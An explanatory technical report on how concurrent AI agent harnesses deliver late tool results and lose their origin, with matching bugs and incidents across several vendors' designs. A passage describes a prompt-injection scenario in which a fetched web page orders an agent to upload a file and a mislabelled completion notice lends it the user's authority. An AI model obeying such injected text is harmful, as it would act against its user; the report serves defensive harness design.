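# Asynchronous tool results and lost provenance in concurrent AI agent harnesses

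## What is an agent harness, and what does a tool result's origin consist of?

An agent harness is the software that lets a language model act, for example by reading files, running commands or searching the web. The model itself only produces text. The harness sends it a request, interprets the reply, carries out any actions specified in the reply and sends back the results. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, two widely used coding agents, are harnesses connected to a model. Some developers call a harness an agent runtime or a scaffold.

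The simplest harness runs one action at a time and waits for it to finish. Many harnesses now start several actions at once, or leave a slow command running in the background while the conversation continues. The results can arrive late, out of order, or in a form that no longer shows which request they answer, what produced them, whose authority they carry, or how old they are. Computer scientists call such facts about the origin of data its provenance. Losing provenance is a new fault in AI agents, but researchers have studied similar faults in concurrent programs for decades.

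### The loop

The application lists the available tools and the format of their inputs, and the model chooses when to use one. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says the model "never runs anything on its own". The harness first sends a request containing the conversation so far and the list of tools. The model replies with text for the person or with one or more tool calls, each naming a tool and its arguments. The harness runs the requested tools, adds their outputs to the conversation as results, and sends the next request. It repeats this until a reply contains no tool call. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same cycle in five steps.

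A turn is everything between the message that starts the work and the moment the harness hands control back. Bolin (2026) notes in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that a single turn could include hundreds of tool calls.

Each tool call has a call id, a string that the result must repeat. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* specifies that the call holds this string in a field named `id` and the result repeats it in `tool_use_id`. OpenAI's newer interface uses `call_id` in both the call and the result. Joshi's (2026) *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, a catalogue of thirty design decisions drawn mainly from building one desktop harness, states that every call the model issues should have exactly one result, matched by its id.

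Codex resends the whole conversation with every request, which Bolin explains OpenAI chose so that each request would stand on its own. This matters for provenance because a harness may hold a command's process ID, start time, working folder and approver's name in memory, but none of that reaches the model unless the harness writes it into the conversation.

### One exchange, run two ways

Suppose a person asks a coding agent whether a project's tests pass. A synchronous harness, which waits for each call before doing anything else, leaves a short record. (The ids and outputs here are invented.)

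| Entry | What the conversation gains | Annotation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person's question about the tests | Starts the turn |
| 2 | A call to `run_tests`, call id `c1` | The harness starts the tests and waits |
| 3 | A result for `c1`: 212 tests passed | Repeats the id and directly follows the call |
| 4 | A text reply reporting that the tests pass | Contains no tool call, so the turn ends |

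Entry 3 would be unambiguous even without the id, because only one call was open and the agent did nothing else while that call ran.

Suppose the person also asks whether the project's README file covers a new option. The model can put both calls into one reply, and Anthropic's *Parallel tool use* lets the application run them together, one after another or in any mixture. This harness starts both at once, so the calls are concurrent, meaning that they overlap in time and neither waits for the other. (The formal definition uses a partial order called happens-before.) Reading the file takes a moment, while the tests take four minutes.

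| Time | What happens | What the conversation gains |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | The person asks about the tests and the README | The question |
| 0:03 | The model replies and the harness starts both calls | `run_tests` with id `c1`, `read_file` with id `c2` |
| 0:04 | The file read finishes | Nothing yet |
| 0:30 | The harness stops waiting for the tests and sends the next request | For `c2`, the text of the README; for `c1`, a note that the command is still running |
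| 0:35 | The model replies in text and the turn ends | A statement that the README omits the option and the tests are still running |
| 4:10 | The tests finish with three failures | Nothing, because `c1` already has its result |
| 4:11 | The harness opens a new turn | A message that a background command has finished, with three failures |

The note for `c1` at 0:30 is a placeholder, which stands in for the output of a call that is still running. The harness can't leave the result out, because Anthropic's service rejects a request if any tool call lacks a result immediately after it, according to Anthropic's *Troubleshooting tool use*. The message at 4:11 is a completion notice, which a harness adds to the conversation to report that background work has ended. Vendors deliver these notices in different ways, but in this example the notice is a new message rather than a tool result, and it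 does not mention `c1`.

Joshi says harnesses commonly end the turn and open a new one for the notice. This claim rests on Joshi's recollection of trying ten other harnesses by hand, without recorded versions or dates, so it is at best a rough guide to practice. Joshi's tests of their own harness are firmer evidence, and one shows that a provisional report can be false. When run for a single task without a window, the harness reported that a command had timed out after three seconds, but the command kept running, completed its side effect and held the turn open for 45 seconds.

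The second record also doesn't show that some of the work overlapped. The table's left-hand column shows this, but the model doesn't receive that column. *Continuous Interaction Diffusion* (2026), a proposal for a different kind of agent runtime, distinguishes when outside work runs from how the model represents it. It observes that in a typical agent, a finished result still becomes a later event in the text, however concurrent the underlying software is. An entry's position therefore reflects when the harness delivered it, and overlapping work appears sequential.

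A race condition is a fault in which the outcome depends on the timing or order of events that nobody controls. `c1` receives a real result if the tests finish within thirty seconds and a placeholder if they don't, which is harmless if the harness handles both cases. It becomes a fault if, for instance, a notice that arrives just as the turn is closing disappears, so that the person hears about the failures only on some days. AI Engineer's *Harness engineering* gives an example from approvals, in which a service sends a reviewer a link before it has created the record meant to receive the answer. If the reviewer answers before the record exists, the service may lose the answer.

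### The four parts of an origin label

To use a tool result safely, the model or the harness needs four pieces of information about it, which this report calls the result's origin label. The term and the division into four are specific to this report. Existing message formats carry parts of the label in different places.

| Part | The fact it records | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Call | Which tool call the result answers | The model can take the output of one command for the output of another. |
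| Producer | Which tool, process or agent produced the text | A helper agent's summary of a test run can pass for the test program's own output. |
| Authority | Whose authority the text carries, if anyone's | Text that a machine generated can count as the person's request or consent. |
| Time | What state of the world the result reflects, and from when | The model can act on a report about files that have since changed. |

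A call id identifies only the call that a result belongs to. Anthropic's general result block has fields for the id, the content and an error flag. The tool's name is in the original call, so the model has to look back to find it. No field records when the tool ran, though a developer can choose to include the time in the content.

The text a model receives may also differ from the structured record the harness keeps. OpenAI (2025) documents an example in Harmony, the prompt format for gpt-oss, its family of models with downloadable weights. The header of a Harmony tool message contains the tool's name but no call id, so the model doesn't receive the ids even if the harness matches them all correctly in its own records. Two outputs from the same tool therefore have identical headers, and the model has to tell them apart by their order and content.

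Time is the easiest part to lose, because an accurate result can become misleading later even if the result itself doesn't change. *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that receive results while they work, gives an example in which a main agent has started several other agents, called subagents. One subagent reports that the tests pass, and another then cleans up the code. The report is still linked to the right call and producer, but it no longer verifies the code in the repository, and no message marks it as outdated. This is similar to a time-of-check to time-of-use bug, in which a program checks some state and later relies on it after the state has changed.

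### Roles, and why "user" need not mean a person

A language model receives its instructions, the person's messages, fetched documents and its own earlier output as one continuous stream of text. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains how role tags divide that stream. Each tag names a role, such as system, user, assistant or tool, which shows whose text follows and mostly determines how much authority it has. OpenAI's Harmony layout ranks the roles, from most to least authority, as system, developer, user, assistant and tool. Other accounts use slightly different lists but also rank tool output last, meaning that the model should treat it as information and not as a command.

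The application sets a message's role, according to the first draft of OpenAI's Model Spec (2024), the company's statement of how its models should behave. A role is therefore the harness's label for where some text came from, and that label can be wrong.

Messages in the user role can also come from sources other than the user. The same draft defined the role as "input from end users, or a catch-all for data" that the developer wants to supply. According to Bolin, Codex inserts a user-role message giving the working directory and the shell before the person's first message, and adds another if the directory changes.

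Anthropic's interface has no tool role and instead puts tool results inside user messages. The April 2026 version of Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* contrasts this with interfaces that use a special role for tools. *role='user' is mostly not human-typed*, an analysis of 88 Claude Code conversations, counted 17,305 entries with the user role. Of these, 14,960 contained a tool result, and only 2,296, or 13.3 per cent, lacked any marker of a tool result or an inserted template. In Codex logs from the same collection, user entries were mostly human input, because Codex stores tool output separately.

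Those figures come from one collection and a simple text filter, and they are better evidence of the risk of misreading logs than of confusion in the model. In Anthropic's format, a tool result inside a user message has its own block type and call id, so both the harness and the model can distinguish it from typed text. A completion notice that a harness adds as ordinary text has no such block. Its role is the only formal indication of its authority, and that indication is wrong if the harness sends the notice in the user role.

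### Accidental loss and prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack that gives low-privilege text the authority of a higher role. In the form most relevant to agents, an outsider hides a command in a web page or an email, intending the model to obey it. The harness fetches the page or email as tool output, and the model obeys the command as though the user had given it.

A tool result can lose its origin by accident, without an outsider's involvement, when the harness drops part of the label or writes the wrong one. The text may still be accurate, like the report of three failed tests above. Such a loss is an ordinary software bug that a developer can reproduce and fix, whereas injection works on the model's judgement and has no comparable fix. Joshi recommends fencing outside text, which means wrapping it in a marker that identifies it as data, but concedes that a fence does not stop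 the text from influencing the model.

The two problems are connected because the wording of a text does not determine whether it is an instruction. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) describes an email requesting project details, sent to an agent whose system prompt forbids sharing them outside the organisation. In one case, the email is only content for the model to process. If the user has asked the agent to respond to emails, the same email implies an instruction to share the details. The model has to decide from context, and the source of the text is a large part of that context.

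Suppose a background fetch returns a web page containing a line that orders the agent to upload a file. As a tool result, the line has the lowest rank, so the attacker has to make it pass for the user's words. If the completion notice copies the page into a user-role message, the harness itself presents the line as coming from the user. The benefit to the attacker is inferred from the message formats, not measured, and even a correct role is weak protection, since Ye and colleagues find that models judge the source of text largely by how it sounds. Joshi lists several related mistakes that would help an attacker in the same way. Harness reminders and reports from repeated background checks inherit the user's authority, sometimes hours after the user last typed anything. In another case, a rule declares text inside reminder tags authoritative, while the harness places recalled memory inside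 the same tags.

A harness can limit the damage by keeping its own record of where each piece of text came from. In Joshi's harness, the permission check never treats text from web pages or other agents as consent to run a command. That rule passed its tests even though the fencing of outside text failed in some places.

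## How does a background result get back to the model?

By the time a background result is ready, the conversation has usually moved past the tool call that requested it. Current systems return the result in one of two ways. OpenAI's scheme keeps the call open until the output is ready, then returns the output as the response to that call. Claude Code, OpenRouter's toolkit and Docker's agent immediately return a placeholder and deliver the output later in a separate message. Either way, a program has to track which job belongs to which call while the job runs, and vendors leave much of that work to the developer's application.

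### A call that stays open

When one of OpenAI's models calls a tool, the turn normally pauses until the tool responds. OpenAI's *Async tool calling* describes an alternative for GPT-6 Astra and later models. If a developer adds `async: true` to a tool's definition, the model continues its reply after calling that tool and may answer a part of the question that doesn't depend on the result. The developer's application, not OpenAI, runs the tool and manages the job. When the job ends, the application sends the output in a later request with the original `call_id`.

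In the earlier example of a four-minute test run, this would remove both the placeholder and the completion notice. Call `c1` would have no result at 0:30, and the three failures would become its only result after 4:10. In the meantime, the application has to keep two identifiers distinct. `previous_response_id` must point to the latest response so that the conversation continues from there, while `call_id` must remain the one from the launch.

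When several jobs are running, the model also needs a way to wait for particular ones. OpenAI suggests that the developer define a synchronous tool for waiting (`wait_for_tasks` in its example) and give every asynchronous tool an extra argument, the task handle. The model makes up a handle for each call, such as `widget_price_1`. The application stores the handle in a registry with the call id and the running job, so it can find the right job when the model waits for `widget_price_1` and return the output to the right call.

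OpenAI doesn't explain why the model needs a handle when each call already has an id. One likely reason is that the model may never see the id, as with gpt-oss. OpenAI's sample outputs repeat the handle inside the result's text, where the model can read it.

The application must register and start a job before it processes any wait that depends on it, because the job's call and the wait call can arrive in one response. Handles must stay unique for the whole conversation, even after their tasks have finished, so the application can't delete registry entries as jobs end. If a second price lookup could reuse `widget_price_1`, the handle would no longer show which lookup a wait referred to. The wait tool returns only a status, and the application must place each output, on its own call id, before that status. Otherwise, the model's context would show both lookups as complete before it showed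 either price. OpenAI also advises developers not to combine async tools with parallel tool calls in its multi-agent mode, but gives no reason.

The model can use the same mechanism to ask the user a question while it keeps working. The application displays the question and later returns the user's answer as the tool's result. It should not complete the call early just to report that the question is on the screen, and if the user dismisses the question, it should return an explicit no-answer result. Returning the answer this way keeps it tied to its question but lowers its formal authority, because the user's words arrive as tool output. The model has to infer from the tool's name and description that a person wrote them.

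OpenAI's result format, like Anthropic's, has no field for when a tool ran, so any such detail has to go in the output. The sample weather tool's output, for instance, includes a `source` field that identifies its data as a demo snapshot.

### A call answered twice

OpenRouter, a company that offers many vendors' models through one interface, publishes a software development kit (SDK) for building agents. When a model calls a background tool, the SDK waits 250 milliseconds by default for it to finish. If it finishes in time, the SDK returns the result like any other. Otherwise the model receives a placeholder containing a task ID, and when the work ends, the SDK adds a `tool_task_result` message before the next model turn. The same tool can therefore leave two different kinds of record, depending on whether it finishes within the waiting period.

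For these tools, the SDK keeps the link between task and call, but the developer must declare an output schema, which describes the result's format. OpenRouter requires one because the SDK has to validate the late result without the original call. The schema checks only the format. A weather report for Paris would pass as the answer to a call about Rome because both have the same fields.

Other jobs run outside the process altogether. OpenRouter's deferred tools hand work, such as a legal review that takes days, to an outside system. The conversation is saved and paused until some process calls `resolve`, `fail` or `cancel` for that task. That process is often handling a webhook, a request that an outside service sends to report an event. Services may send the same webhook twice, so each task can be settled only once. A second attempt raises `ToolTaskAlreadySettledError`, and the model receives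 a single result.

The settle-once rule protects against duplicates but not forgeries. OpenRouter warns that the model treats any value injected by `resolve` as a tool result, so the application must authenticate the webhook first because the SDK cannot. A forged report with a valid task ID would be linked to the correct call but attributed to the wrong producer.

The SDK also gives the model one built-in tool, `task`, for checking on running work, reading its logs, steering it or cancelling it. If the running work is another agent, that agent receives the steering text as a user message at its next turn boundary. The parent model's guidance therefore has the same authority as a user's message in the child's conversation, although no person wrote it.

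Claude Code also answers background calls twice. The model can start a shell command in the background with `run_in_background: true`. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, Claude Code also moves a command to the background if it reaches its timeout, which is two minutes unless the model sets a longer one. It stops some commands instead, including any that run `git`. The placeholder for a timed-out command reports the timeout and gives a task ID and the path of the file collecting the output. If the command included a directory change, the placeholder also states that the change doesn't apply to later commands.

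When the work ends, Claude Code issues a completion notice. According to HexDocs' *ClaudeCode.Message.SystemMessage.TaskNotification*, which documents a third-party SDK for Claude Code, the notice's fields include the task ID, a final status, the output file, a summary and, optionally, the ID of the original tool call. Without the call's ID, only the task ID in the placeholder, which may be many messages earlier, connects the notice to the call.

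Notices for shell commands also include the command itself, which helps identify the producer. Since 9 November 2026, Anthropic has included only the start and end of commands over 1,000 characters, to save space in the model's context (Anthropic, 2026). Two long commands that differ only in the middle could look the same in their notices, though their task IDs would still differ.

A placeholder can also report a launch that never happened. Claude Code's `Workflow` tool, which runs a script that coordinates several agents, returns immediately and delivers its result later. Anthropic notes that if the script fails its syntax check, the tool still returns the status `async_launched`, with an `error` field set, but the script never runs. A program that reads only the status would wait for a result that never arrives.

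The model, the user or a timeout can move a call to the background. Anthropic's *Interactive mode* describes a key combination that sends the user's queued messages immediately. If a shell command or subagent is running at that moment, it moves to the background and Claude reads the messages in the same turn. Since 3 November, sending a message to a running background agent has also moved whatever command that agent is running to the background. A harness therefore can't determine at launch whether a call will return its real result or a placeholder, so it has to record the details of every call.

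Some calls produce many late messages. Claude Code's `Monitor` tool runs a command in the background and passes each line of output to the model as an event, which arrives in the conversation as a new message (Anthropic, 2026). Because one call can produce many messages, each message needs its own link to that call. Docker's *Background Jobs Tool* describes a simpler system. The agent returns a job ID immediately, and if the developer turns on a setting called recall, a later message delivers a short completion sentence and the output.

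### A job on another machine

Many tools run on servers that the harness's developer doesn't control. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for calling them, in which the harness acts as the client. Its Tasks extension covers calls too slow to answer in one exchange. Vaswani (2026), in *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension*, describes how the extension changed between the experimental version of November 2025 and the current one, which accompanies the specification of 28 July 2026. The client originally had to request a task with each call, but now it declares in each request that it can handle tasks, and the server decides whether to create one.

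The full specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, sets out the exchange:

1. The client calls a tool and includes the declaration that it supports tasks.
2. The server replies with either an ordinary result or a task. A task has an ID, a status, two timestamps, a lifetime and usually a suggested interval between polls.
3. The client polls with `tasks/get` and the task ID, or subscribes to notifications that contain the same information.
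4. If the server needs something from the user, the status changes to `input_required`, and the client answers through `tasks/update`.
5. When the work is done, the reply to the next poll contains what the original call would have returned.

Only the task ID connects the last step to the first. In the specification's worked example, the client calls the tool in request 2, and the output arrives in the reply to request 8. That reply contains the task ID but not the tool's name, its arguments or the original request number. The model's own call ID doesn't appear in the exchange. The client must therefore record which call and tool the task ID refers to when the task begins.

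Several Model Context Protocol rules prevent races. The server must not return a task ID until a poll for that ID would succeed, which prevents the kind of race described earlier for approvals. Each request for user input has a key that the server may never reuse within the task, so a late answer can't be mistaken for a reply to a newer request. Once a task is completed, failed or cancelled, its state must not change.

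MCP is also the only one of these designs that documents timestamps as a required part of the job's record. `createdAt` and `lastUpdatedAt` show when the task was created and last updated, not how old the information in its result is. If a task reads a file in its first second and finishes ten minutes later, `lastUpdatedAt` makes the file's contents look ten minutes newer than they are. The specification does not require the client to show either timestamp to the model.

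The protocol is more explicit about authority. A server's request for user input through a task deserves the same caution as a direct request, because "a task is not a higher-trust channel". The task ID may work as a bearer token, meaning that anyone who has it can retrieve the result, so the server must make it impossible to guess. *Tasks Extension* (Chang and McCaffrey, 2026), the proposal behind the current version, removed the method for listing tasks because many servers have no reliable way to tie a task to a particular caller, so a list could expose one caller's tasks to another. The proposal also requires an authorization check on every request about a task.

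The protocol covers only what passes between server and client, so it leaves open how the client presents the result to the model. The simplest choice, which the specification permits, is for the client to poll without involving the model and then give it one ordinary result at the end. FastMCP's *Background Tasks* describes a client library that handles the polling, so the calling code mostly doesn't have to handle tasks differently from ordinary calls. This makes the link between call and result as reliable as in a synchronous harness, but the model has to wait for the result.

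Claude Code offers both options. Since 6 November 2026, its terminal version has moved a call to the background as soon as an MCP server turns it into a task, and it gives Claude the result when the task finishes. Setting the variable `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_MCP_TASK_BACKGROUND` makes Claude Code wait inside the original tool call instead, and `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_MCP_TASKS=1` turns off support for tasks. In the default mode, Claude Code has to match the server's task ID to the model's original call. Anthropic's release notes don't describe what form the result takes when it reaches the model.

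### A whole run in the background

Microsoft's *Handling Long-Running Operations with Background Responses* (2026) describes a mechanism that looks similar but covers an entire agent run. In its Agent Framework, an application can start a run and receive a continuation token that captures the run's current state. The application polls by sending the token back, and while the run continues, each reply contains a new token for the next poll. A reply without a token means the run has stopped because the answer is ready, the run failed, or it needs more input, so a missing token alone doesn't show that the run succeeded.

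OpenAI has a comparable feature called Background mode, which it distinguishes from async tools because the model's own response runs in the background.

A continuation token identifies a run, not a tool call, which is enough when a person is waiting for the answer. If a developer offers the run as a tool to another agent, the application has to record which of that agent's calls the run is answering, because Microsoft doesn't describe anything in the token that identifies the call. The receiving model also needs to know that another model wrote the answer.

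### When the conversation ends first

A background task can keep running after the conversation that started it ends. OpenRouter gives developers three options for handling this. The default, `drain`, waits for running tasks and gives the model extra turns, without tools, to include their results in its answer. `detach` returns the answer immediately and lets the tasks continue, but drops their results unless the developer has set up storage, in which case it saves them marked as orphaned. `cancel` aborts the tasks. Under `detach`, a task can change files or send messages after the model has given its final answer, and no model will be told whether the task succeeded.

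In Claude Code, whether a background command keeps running after a final response depends on what started it. A command started by a foreground subagent, one whose parent is waiting for it, stops when that subagent gives its final response. Claude Code marks such commands with the field `backgroundEndsWithFinalResponse` so that software reading the record can identify them. Commands started by the main conversation or a background subagent continue after a final response.

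The exception is a non-interactive run, which a script starts with the `-p` flag. In such a run, according to Anthropic, Claude Code terminates a background shell command about five seconds after the final result, once its input has closed. If the four-minute test run had happened this way, Claude Code would have stopped the command shortly after the reply at 0:35, and nobody would have learned of the three failures. Claude Code does wait for background subagents and workflows, because their results are part of the final output. By default, it stops waiting after ten minutes with no activity.

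The MCP and Microsoft documentation both advise clients to save task IDs or continuation tokens in permanent storage, so that a restarted program can resume polling. An MCP client should also save which tool and call each task ID belongs to, because the ID alone will retrieve the output after a restart but won't identify its source. Saved identifiers also expire. An MCP server may discard a task once its lifetime has passed, which is one minute in one of the specification's examples and an hour in another. How long Microsoft's tokens last depends on how long the underlying service retains data.

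OpenAI sets no rule for jobs that outlast a conversation. The application runs them, so it also decides what happens to them.

### The role of a late result

The table compares the designs as their vendors document them.

| Design | What identifies the job | How the result arrives | Role shown to the model | If the session or run has ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, async tools | Call id, plus a task handle if there is a wait tool | As the output of the original call, in a later request | Tool output | Not documented; left to the application |
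| OpenRouter, background tools | Task ID | `tool_task_result` message before the next model turn | Not documented | Developer chooses `drain`, `detach` or `cancel` |
| OpenRouter, deferred tools | Task ID | An outside process reports it, and the paused conversation resumes | Not documented | Another process can resume the saved conversation |
| Model Context Protocol, Tasks | Task ID | Reply to a poll, or a notification, sent to the client | Not specified; left to the client | Client can resume polling until the server discards the task |
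| Anthropic, Claude Code background commands | Task ID and output file, sometimes the call id | Completion notice | Not documented | With `-p`, the command stops after about five seconds; other exits not documented |
| Anthropic, MCP tasks in Claude Code | MCP task ID on the server's side; otherwise not documented | Claude receives the result when the task finishes | Not documented | Not documented |
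| Microsoft, background responses | Continuation token for the whole run | Agent's response to a poll, sent to the application | Not applicable, unless the application passes it to another model | Application can resume with a saved token while the service retains the data |

The role is the least documented of these properties. In OpenAI's scheme, a result returned under the original call id is tool output whenever it arrives. In a placeholder design, the placeholder has already answered the call, so the real output needs another kind of message, and the harness must choose that message's role.

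HexDocs lists the type of Claude Code's completion notice as `system`, but this is the type of an event that Claude Code sends to other software. It doesn't establish the role under which Claude reads the text.

A small Go agent library documented on pkg.go.dev has a function that wraps each completion notice in a user-role message. The message uses XML tags that imitate patterns Claude already recognises, according to the library's documentation. The tags are a clue to what produced the text, but the message is still labelled as the user's, so a model may mistake the notice for something the user wrote.

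## How does a result end up attached to the wrong call?

A result reaches the wrong call when the harness identifies calls by something that isn't unique, such as their place in a queue or a number another call also has. The output itself is usually correct, so checking its format rarely reveals the mistake.

### Matching by position and by id

Suppose a model's reply contains two calls to look up prices. Call `c1` looks up the price of a widget ($12) and takes eight seconds. Call `c2` looks up the price of a gadget ($15) and takes two. The harness starts both at once. When each price comes back, the harness has to match it to the call that produced it.

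The simplest method is a first-in-first-out list. The harness keeps its open calls in the order they started and gives each output to the call at the front:

```
open_calls = [c1, c2]

when an output arrives:
    call = remove the first item from open_calls
    record the output as the result of call
```

The alternative is a map, in which the harness looks up each call by its id:

```
open_calls = {c1: widget lookup, c2: gadget lookup}

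when an output arrives with an id:
    if the id is not in open_calls:
        log the output and stop
    remove the id from open_calls
    record the output as the result of that id
```

| Time | What happens | With the list | With the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Both lookups start | `c1` is at the front | Both ids are open |
| 2 s | The gadget's price, $15, arrives | `c1`, the widget call, gets $15 | `c2` gets $15 |
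| 8 s | The widget's price, $12, arrives | `c2`, the gadget call, gets $12 | `c1` gets $12 |

The swapped results look normal because each call has exactly one result and both results are prices. One widget and one gadget cost $27 in total either way, but an order for ten widgets and one gadget would come to $162 instead of $135. If the widget lookup had finished first, both prices would have been attached to the right calls, so a developer who tests with fast local tools may never see the fault.

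The map works only if each output comes with its call's id, but a function that looks up a price returns only the price. The harness therefore has to attach the id when it starts the call. One way is to give each call its own callback, a function that already contains the id and runs when the work ends. This gets harder when the work passes through a thread pool or another company's server, because those often use their own identifiers.

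The model may still mix up results that the harness has matched correctly. A model that isn't given call ids, such as gpt-oss, would have to tell the two prices apart by their order. If the harness stores results in the order they finish, $15 comes before $12, and a model that matches results to calls in order will swap them. The harness can avoid this by storing results in call order.

### How far Joshi's evidence goes

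Card T2 in Joshi's catalogue covers the choice between a list and a map. Each of the thirty cards sets out a decision, the options and their drawbacks, an invariant (a statement that should always be true), the corner cases that break it, and a test. Joshi splits the invariants into 83 clauses and tags each by its evidence. Fifty-six are Tested, meaning that a test in Joshi's own harness, Crewroom, passed when Joshi recorded the evidence. Twelve are Believed, and fifteen are Open, which covers both unresolved questions and clauses that Crewroom is known to break.

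For 24 of the cards, including the four discussed here, the recorded evidence comes only from scripted providers, which are test stand-ins for the model service that return fixed replies at controlled times. They work well for testing timing faults because a test can make `c2` finish before `c1` on every run, but they don't measure how often real models and networks produce that order.

Joshi also applied a thirty-item checklist to Crewroom. Eleven items held, fourteen failed and five were not tested. An item fails if any tested part of it fails, so a card whose main clause is Tested can still fail the checklist.

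| Card | Main rule | Weakest clause | Checklist verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2 | Every call that the person saw start ends exactly once | None; both clauses are Tested | Held |
| T3 | Only read-only calls start before the model's reply ends | An abandoned reply never passes for a complete one (Open) | Did not hold |
| S1 | The log records a call with side effects before its tool runs | A call that never started is reported as not run (Open) | Held |
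| S3 | Each message reaches the model in exactly one request | The message appears in one place on screen (Believed) | Not tested |

Joshi built the harness, wrote the checklist and graded the result, with no second rater. Some of the rules came from other harnesses Joshi had studied. Joshi had little reason to invent faults in their own product, so the catalogue is good evidence that these failures can happen in working software, but it can't show how common they are elsewhere.

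### An entry left in the queue

A first-in-first-out list can match results to the wrong calls even when calls run one at a time. Suppose the user presses Stop while call `c0` is open, and the harness doesn't clear the list. In the next turn `c0` is still at the front, so it receives the output of `c1`, and every later match is also off by one. Card T2 includes this case, which Joshi describes as closing the wrong row on the screen. If the harness used the same list for results sent to the model, those would be attached to the wrong calls too.

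A fault of this kind exposed ChatGPT users' data in March 2023. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* explains that the company's servers cached user information in Redis, a fast data store, and reached it through a shared pool of connections. Each connection behaved like two queues, where a caller put its request on one and took the next response from the other. If the server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the response, the response stayed on the queue, and the next caller to use that connection could receive it.

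The leftover data usually caused a server error, but sometimes it had the type the new caller expected, so the server accepted it as valid even if it belonged to someone else. The fault became serious at 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March, when a change to OpenAI's server caused a spike in cancelled requests.

Some users saw another person's conversation titles. OpenAI also found that the bug may have exposed payment-related information, including email addresses and the last four digits of card numbers, for 1.2 per cent of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active in one nine-hour window. It believed that the number of subscribers whose data actually reached someone else was extremely low.

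OpenAI had the Redis library patched and added a check that cached data matches the user requesting it. That check is possible because a user's record identifies its owner. The price lookups can't be checked this way unless their output names the product, because $15 is a plausible price for either one.

### Ids that two calls share

A map works only if each id stays unique for as long as a result might arrive. Joshi notes that a weak model may give several calls in one reply the same id, or leave their ids blank. If both price lookups have a blank id, the second entry in the map replaces the first. The gadget call then gets whichever price arrives first, and the widget call gets none.

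Retries can also duplicate an id. To save time, many harnesses start read-only calls while the model's reply is still arriving. If the connection drops, the harness discards the partial reply and requests a new one, which may reuse the old ids. Suppose `c1` identified the widget lookup in the discarded reply and identifies the gadget lookup in the new one. If the widget lookup is still running, its price will arrive under `c1`, and the map will match it to the gadget call.

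Card T3 covers what an abandoned reply leaves behind. If Crewroom recognises that a reply was cut off, it stops the calls that started early, gives each a result marked as discarded, and withdraws the partial text. The checklist revealed that when a reply's stream closed without giving a reason, Crewroom instead showed and stored the partial reply as if it were complete.

Joshi describes two other ways an abandoned reply can mislead the model. A command that the reply started can keep running under an id the model never received, and the harness can report that a file read did not run when it did. Limiting early starts to read-only calls reduces the harm, because repeating a file read wastes a little time but doesn't spend money as a repeated payment would.

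Ids can also be unique within each client but not across all the clients that share a server. In the Model Context Protocol, each request has a number so that the client can match the response to it, and the standard client libraries count up from 0. GitHub's security advisory *GHSA-345P-7CG4-V4C7* (2026) describes servers that used one transport, the object that handles a connection, for several clients at once. The transport kept a single map from request numbers to connections. If two clients each had a request number 3 open, the later entry replaced the earlier one, and the first client's response went to the second client. The second client was also waiting for a response numbered 3, so it had no obvious reason to reject this one.

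The advisory covers a related fault in servers that connected one server object to several transports. The object stored a reference to only the latest transport. A request already running when a new transport connected still returned its result correctly, but a request that arrived later on an older connection did not, and its client timed out. Progress updates and the server's questions to the user could also be misrouted, so a different person might see the questions. Messages sent while a request was running were misrouted silently only if the request numbers also collided. Otherwise the transport raised an error.

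Both faults mostly affected servers that keep no session between requests, and neither affects a server with only one client. OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026) describes the vulnerability as a high-severity race condition in versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3 of the official TypeScript kit. Version 1.26.0 raises an error if an application reuses either object in these ways. The `mcp-handler` package is built on the kit, and according to GitLab's *GHSA-w2fm-25vw-vh7f* (2026), its versions before 1.1.0 accepted vulnerable versions of it, which let clients share authentication details as well as tool results. A server could then lose track of whose authority a request carried, as well as which call a result answered.

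### Calls that end twice

When something interrupts a call, the harness writes a stand-in result so the call doesn't go unanswered, but the real result may still arrive later. Many things can interrupt a call. Joshi counts 21 distinct outcomes for a call in Crewroom's code, and each must leave exactly one result.

Card S1 covers crashes. The harness logs each call with side effects before the tool starts, and logs each result before showing it. After a restart, it gives each call without a result a placeholder that reads "outcome unknown, check before repeating". This passed Crewroom's checklist, with one known flaw. A call that never started gets the same text, although the harness should report that it did not run. The model may then check for work that never happened, which is safer than repeating work that was already done.

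The stand-in can also turn out to be wrong, because a tool's own process may survive the crash. Joshi saw this in other harnesses, where a command finished after the harness had reported it as interrupted. In Crewroom, the command died with the harness in all three runs. But in three further runs, Joshi pressed Ctrl-C during a thirty-second command, and Crewroom immediately recorded that the command had been aborted before completion. Each time, the command kept running and finished its side effect.

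OpenRouter's settle-once rule for deferred tools would block a second result here. That keeps the conversation well formed but leaves the false statement that the command was aborted. The harness would need to report the actual outcome in a separate message.

Timers can be mixed up between calls in the same way as results. Claude Code uses a watchdog timer to detect stalled calls to tools on MCP servers. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) records a fix on 17 April for a fault in which a message about one call could turn off the watchdog for another concurrent call. The results may still have gone to the right calls, but if the unprotected call's server then stopped responding, the watchdog would no longer detect it. The one-line entry gives no cause, though a single timer shared between calls would behave this way.

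### Background output that answers the next prompt

The Agent Client Protocol (ACP) connects editors and other front ends to coding agents. An adapter translates between ACP and Anthropic's SDK for Claude. The adapter's `prompt()` function sent the user's message to the SDK, then read the SDK's output until it reached a message marked `result`, which it treated as the end of the reply.

This was a safe assumption only if nothing else could produce output. timvisher-dd (2026), in *fix*, a proposed change to the adapter opened on 27 February, traces what happened when a shell command was still running in the background:

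1. The model finished its reply, and `prompt()` returned at the `result` message.
2. The background command ended. The kit issued a completion notice, and the model took an extra turn to respond to it.
3. Nothing was reading the kit's output at that point, so the notice, the model's response and a second `result` message waited in a buffer.
4. The user answered an earlier question with "yes". The adapter called `prompt()` again, which read the waiting messages first and returned at the old `result`.

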